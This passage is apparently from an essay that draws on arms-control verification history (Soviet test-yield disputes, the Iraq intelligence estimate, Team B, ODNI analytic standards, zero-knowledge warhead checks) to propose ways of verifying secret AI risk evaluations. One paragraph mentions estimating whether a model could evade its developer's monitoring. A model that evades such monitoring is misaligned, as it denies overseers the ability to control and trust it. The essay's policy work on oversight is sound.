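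*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains why the official figure was so low. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula needed correcting, but they recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, legal tests near the limit looked like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and anyone unfamiliar with the formula would not have known that it included a safety margin.

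Some critics thought the correction was political in the other direction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and had made tests of about 300 kilotons count as legal. The seismic evidence is against this, since the correction was too small. But officials hadn't explained their choice, so the suspicion was understandable.

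### How the yield dispute ended

The challengers had public data to work with, which critics of a secret method seldom have. Seismic waves cross borders, so stations around the world recorded the tests and published their readings, and the United States had declassified the yields of some of its own tests. Many of the challengers also had government ties. Evernden worked for the US Geological Survey and Marsh for a government laboratory, and Evernden's early studies of the problem came out of the Defense Department, which cleared them for publication.

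Lynn Sykes and colleagues at Columbia University used a correction of 0.35 with their own magnitudes and calculations, and estimated that the six largest Kazakh tests of 1976 to 1986 averaged 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction but still got about 175 kilotons for the largest tests. They expected the excess over the 150-kiloton limit to have a geological explanation, but admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated one. A fair-minded reader in 1987 could therefore have concluded that the official estimates were much too high without being certain that every Soviet test was legal.

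The Office of Technology Assessment's best check was to apply the same method to American tests. With a correction below 0.35, the method put about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests above the limit, along with roughly the same number of American tests. If two countries both test up to a limit, random error will put some of the estimates above it.

Officials also misdescribed that error. The method was accurate to "a factor of 2", meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test estimated at 150 could therefore, "with 95 percent probability", be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below. A country that cheated also couldn't control whether the error made its test look smaller or larger. A 200-kiloton test would be measured under the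 limit about one time in five, so if the errors were random, three such tests would all be measured under it less than 1% of the time.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic readings with CORRTEX, which uses a cable beside the bomb that the shock wave crushes. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and it probably was, since the CORRTEX reading exceeded the limit by less than the method's margin of error.

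The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests. The US government refused to publish them, although, according to van der Vink and Paine, it had Soviet permission. A Soviet journal then listed the yields of many tests. A station in Norway had recorded the kind of wave needed to estimate yield for four of the recent tests, and its readings matched the announced yields to within 30%. In February 1990 the Bush administration replaced "likely" violation in its annual report with a vaguer phrase about what "past evidence suggested". The Senate approved the treaty that September, with new rules for on-site measurement.

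Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so he was a party to the dispute. But statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, which designs American warheads, also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

A calibration shot is an explosion of known yield that anchors the formula. An AI evaluator with a private test could do something similar by running the test on several downloadable models and publishing their scores. Outsiders can study those models as closely as they like, so they would notice if the test rated a weak one as nearly expert. An evaluator that deliberately errs on the side of caution could also publish its best estimate and its safety margin separately. Neither step would reveal any of the test's questions. Outsiders would still have no equivalent of the Norwegian station for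 models that a company uses only internally, because they would know only what the company discloses about them.

### The public version of the Iraq estimate

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, and the CIA released a public white paper based on it. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in a July 2004 report.

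The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* compares a sentence in the classified text with its public version. The classified sentence began "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" and named four chemical agents. The public version dropped "We assess that" and put "probably" before the list of agents. Readers of the public version could tell that officials were unsure which agents Iraq was making, but not that the claim of renewed production was itself a judgement rather than an established fact.

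An account posted by Global Policy Forum describes another deletion, the admission that "we have little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. The committee concluded that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. The white paper also obscured dissent, as the National Security Archive (2004) pointed out. The State Department's intelligence bureau had disagreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the committee later agreed with the bureau. The white paper attributed the nuclear judgement to most analysts, so readers could guess that somebody disagreed but not who or why.

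Cutting the line about "little specific information" can be defended, since Iraq could have learned from it how little the United States knew. A developer might likewise have a good reason not to announce which dangerous abilities it failed to test. But including the words "we assess", or reporting that one agency disagreed, would not have exposed a source.

Restoring the caveats would have fixed only part of the problem. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports the committee's finding that the main judgements in the classified estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Even policymakers who had the full text didn't get an adequate account of the uncertainty.

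A judgement can also be reasonable without direct evidence if readers know it is an inference. The estimate said Iraq had up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, and its classified text explained that there was "no direct evidence" for this, according to the committee's conclusions as reprinted by OnTheIssues. The committee thought the figure was reasonable.

This suggests that the public version of an AI risk report should state how confident the judgement is, what kind of evidence supports it and whether anyone disagreed, even when the evidence itself stays secret. If seven of a developer's ten reviewers thought a model was below a danger threshold and three thought it was above, the developer could publish the split and each side's reasons in a few sentences. Someone with access to both the public and full versions should then compare them, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

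Outsiders were much slower to catch the Iraq error than the seismic one. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) said that the intelligence failure had been evident from open sources for many months, and that its own January 2004 report had found virtually the same faults as the Senate committee did. But that report came ten months after the invasion. Before the war, nobody could measure Iraqi stockpiles from a distance.

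### Team B and the choice of a second opinion

In 1976 George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to a presidential advisory board's proposal to let outside experts assess the same secret data that government analysts used to estimate Soviet strategic forces. The outside experts became known as Team B.

The best-known panel, on Soviet objectives, accused the CIA of consistently underestimating the Soviet threat and of relying on hard technical data instead of asking what Soviet leaders wanted. It concluded that Soviet leaders were aiming for superiority and thought about war in offensive terms.

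Team B's warnings about Soviet strength held up badly. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a critical account, points out that Soviet military production began to stagnate in the mid-1970s, just as the panel was warning of its growth. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as it had. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, a defense written ten years after the panel, presents it as a step in turning American strategy away from mutual assured destruction.

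The officials who led the arms build-up of the 1980s didn't consider overestimating a serious mistake. The Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary for most of that decade, responding to a study by congressional auditors. "Yes, we used a worst-case analysis", he said, and argued that being wrong was too dangerous. Planning for the worst case is defensible, but it misleads the public if they take the worst case for a best estimate. The low seismic correction was misleading in the same way.

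The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* examined the procedure and declined to judge whose estimates were right. It found outside review legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms valid, especially on technical questions, but said the panel on Soviet objectives "reflected the views of only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". Paul Nitze, Richard Pipes and William Van Cleave of Team B later had leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for a tougher line on Moscow. The panel's conclusion therefore revealed less about the secret data than it appeared to.

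AI evaluators could guard against this by writing down what they expect before seeing anything confidential. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance that a model could evade its developer's monitoring at 20% and another puts it at 60%. If they read the same files and end up at 35% and 45%, the files contain evidence that changes the minds of people who disagree. If they stay at 20% and 60%, the evidence hasn't settled much, and readers should treat either report mainly as its author's opinion. The evaluators could publish all four numbers without disclosing the files' contents.

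### Rules for wording a secret judgement

The Iraq estimate also changed how American analysts have to write. The National Intelligence University lists it among estimates that used terms of confidence without explaining them. In a 2004 law, Congress required checks on the quality of analysis, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, turned that requirement into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The later version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and explain any change from earlier judgements. They can do most of this in public without identifying a source.

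The directive also gives words of probability fixed meanings. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "unlikely" 20% to 45%. Confidence is separate from probability and depends on how good the evidence is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can be highly confident in that figure. We might also give 50% to an event we know nothing about, but with very low confidence. Analysts may not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse them.

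A developer could write in the same way: "It is unlikely that a novice could complete this task with the model's help. Our confidence is low, because only 12 people took part in the study." Fixed probability ranges would also make changes easier to interpret. When Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers couldn't tell from the words alone whether the risk had grown by half or tenfold. ODNI's ranges wouldn't help much, because the lowest one covers 1% to 5%. AI developers would need a scale with much finer steps near zero.

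Such rules aren't easy to enforce. *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) criticises the scale that officials use to grade reports against the standards. A carefully worded claim can also be impossible to check. In 2020 the State Department said it "assesses" that Russia had carried out nuclear weapons experiments that created some yield, but admitted that it didn't know how many, if any, had reached a self-sustaining reaction. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) cites this finding, which the Biden administration repeated in 2022, as evidence that Russia applies a looser standard than the United States. The statement was clearer about uncertainty than the Iraq white paper. But distant seismometers may not detect explosions that small, so outsiders can't use seismic records to check, as Sykes and Evernden did.

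### Checking a warhead without learning its design

A more ambitious idea from arms control is to prove a fact about a secret object without revealing the secret. When a country promises to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it hands over are real warheads, but the design is among the country's most closely guarded secrets. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Both sides then have to trust the device. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston say that this requirement makes inspection systems more complex and harder to certify.

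One proposed check compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and it never records the secret.

1. The host prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors in secret. Each detector already holds a count that is the "negative" of the reference warhead. Where the warhead would let through 1,200 neutrons, for example, the host preloads 3,800, so the total will be 5,000.
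2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
3. Both objects receive the same beam of neutrons.
4. The inspector reads the detectors. If the object matches, every detector shows about 5,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

If the host has removed some material and 1,500 neutrons get through at that spot, the detector shows 5,300. Random variation is about 70 either way, so the difference stands out.

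A dishonest host could preload one set to match a fake object. But the inspector might put that set behind the real warhead, and the counts would be wrong. The host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3% chance over five rounds. The method still requires a genuine reference warhead. An inspector might choose it at random from warheads on deployed missiles, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

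No arms control treaty uses the idea. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014, relied on computer simulations. A year later APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported "relatively little progress", and Goldston explained that there was little need for it at the time. In 2016 a Princeton team made the comparison work in a laboratory, using patterns of metal cubes in place of warheads.

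The *Nature* paper suggests that the approach could also work for comparing other kinds of confidential data. Much of the approach is unnecessary for AI, because a model is a file and anyone who holds it can compute its digital fingerprint, which is not possible with plutonium. Secure hardware can already tie a test result to the fingerprint of the model tested. A regulator could use this to confirm that a company is running the model an evaluator examined, without receiving a copy.

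The inspector's random choice is also worth copying. A company could register the fingerprints of all the models it uses internally, and an evaluator could pick which ones to examine only after the list was final. This would be a weaker check than the one on warheads, where cheating risks exposure in every round. If one of 20 registered models had a concealed problem, an evaluator who examined five at random would find it only a quarter of the time. The evaluator would never examine a model that the company left off the list.

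No such protocol can show that a model is safe. The warhead check works because inspectors can compare an item with a genuine warhead, but evaluators have no agreed reference for a safe or dangerous model. They can confirm that two models are the same, but they still have to judge whether the risk from either is low.
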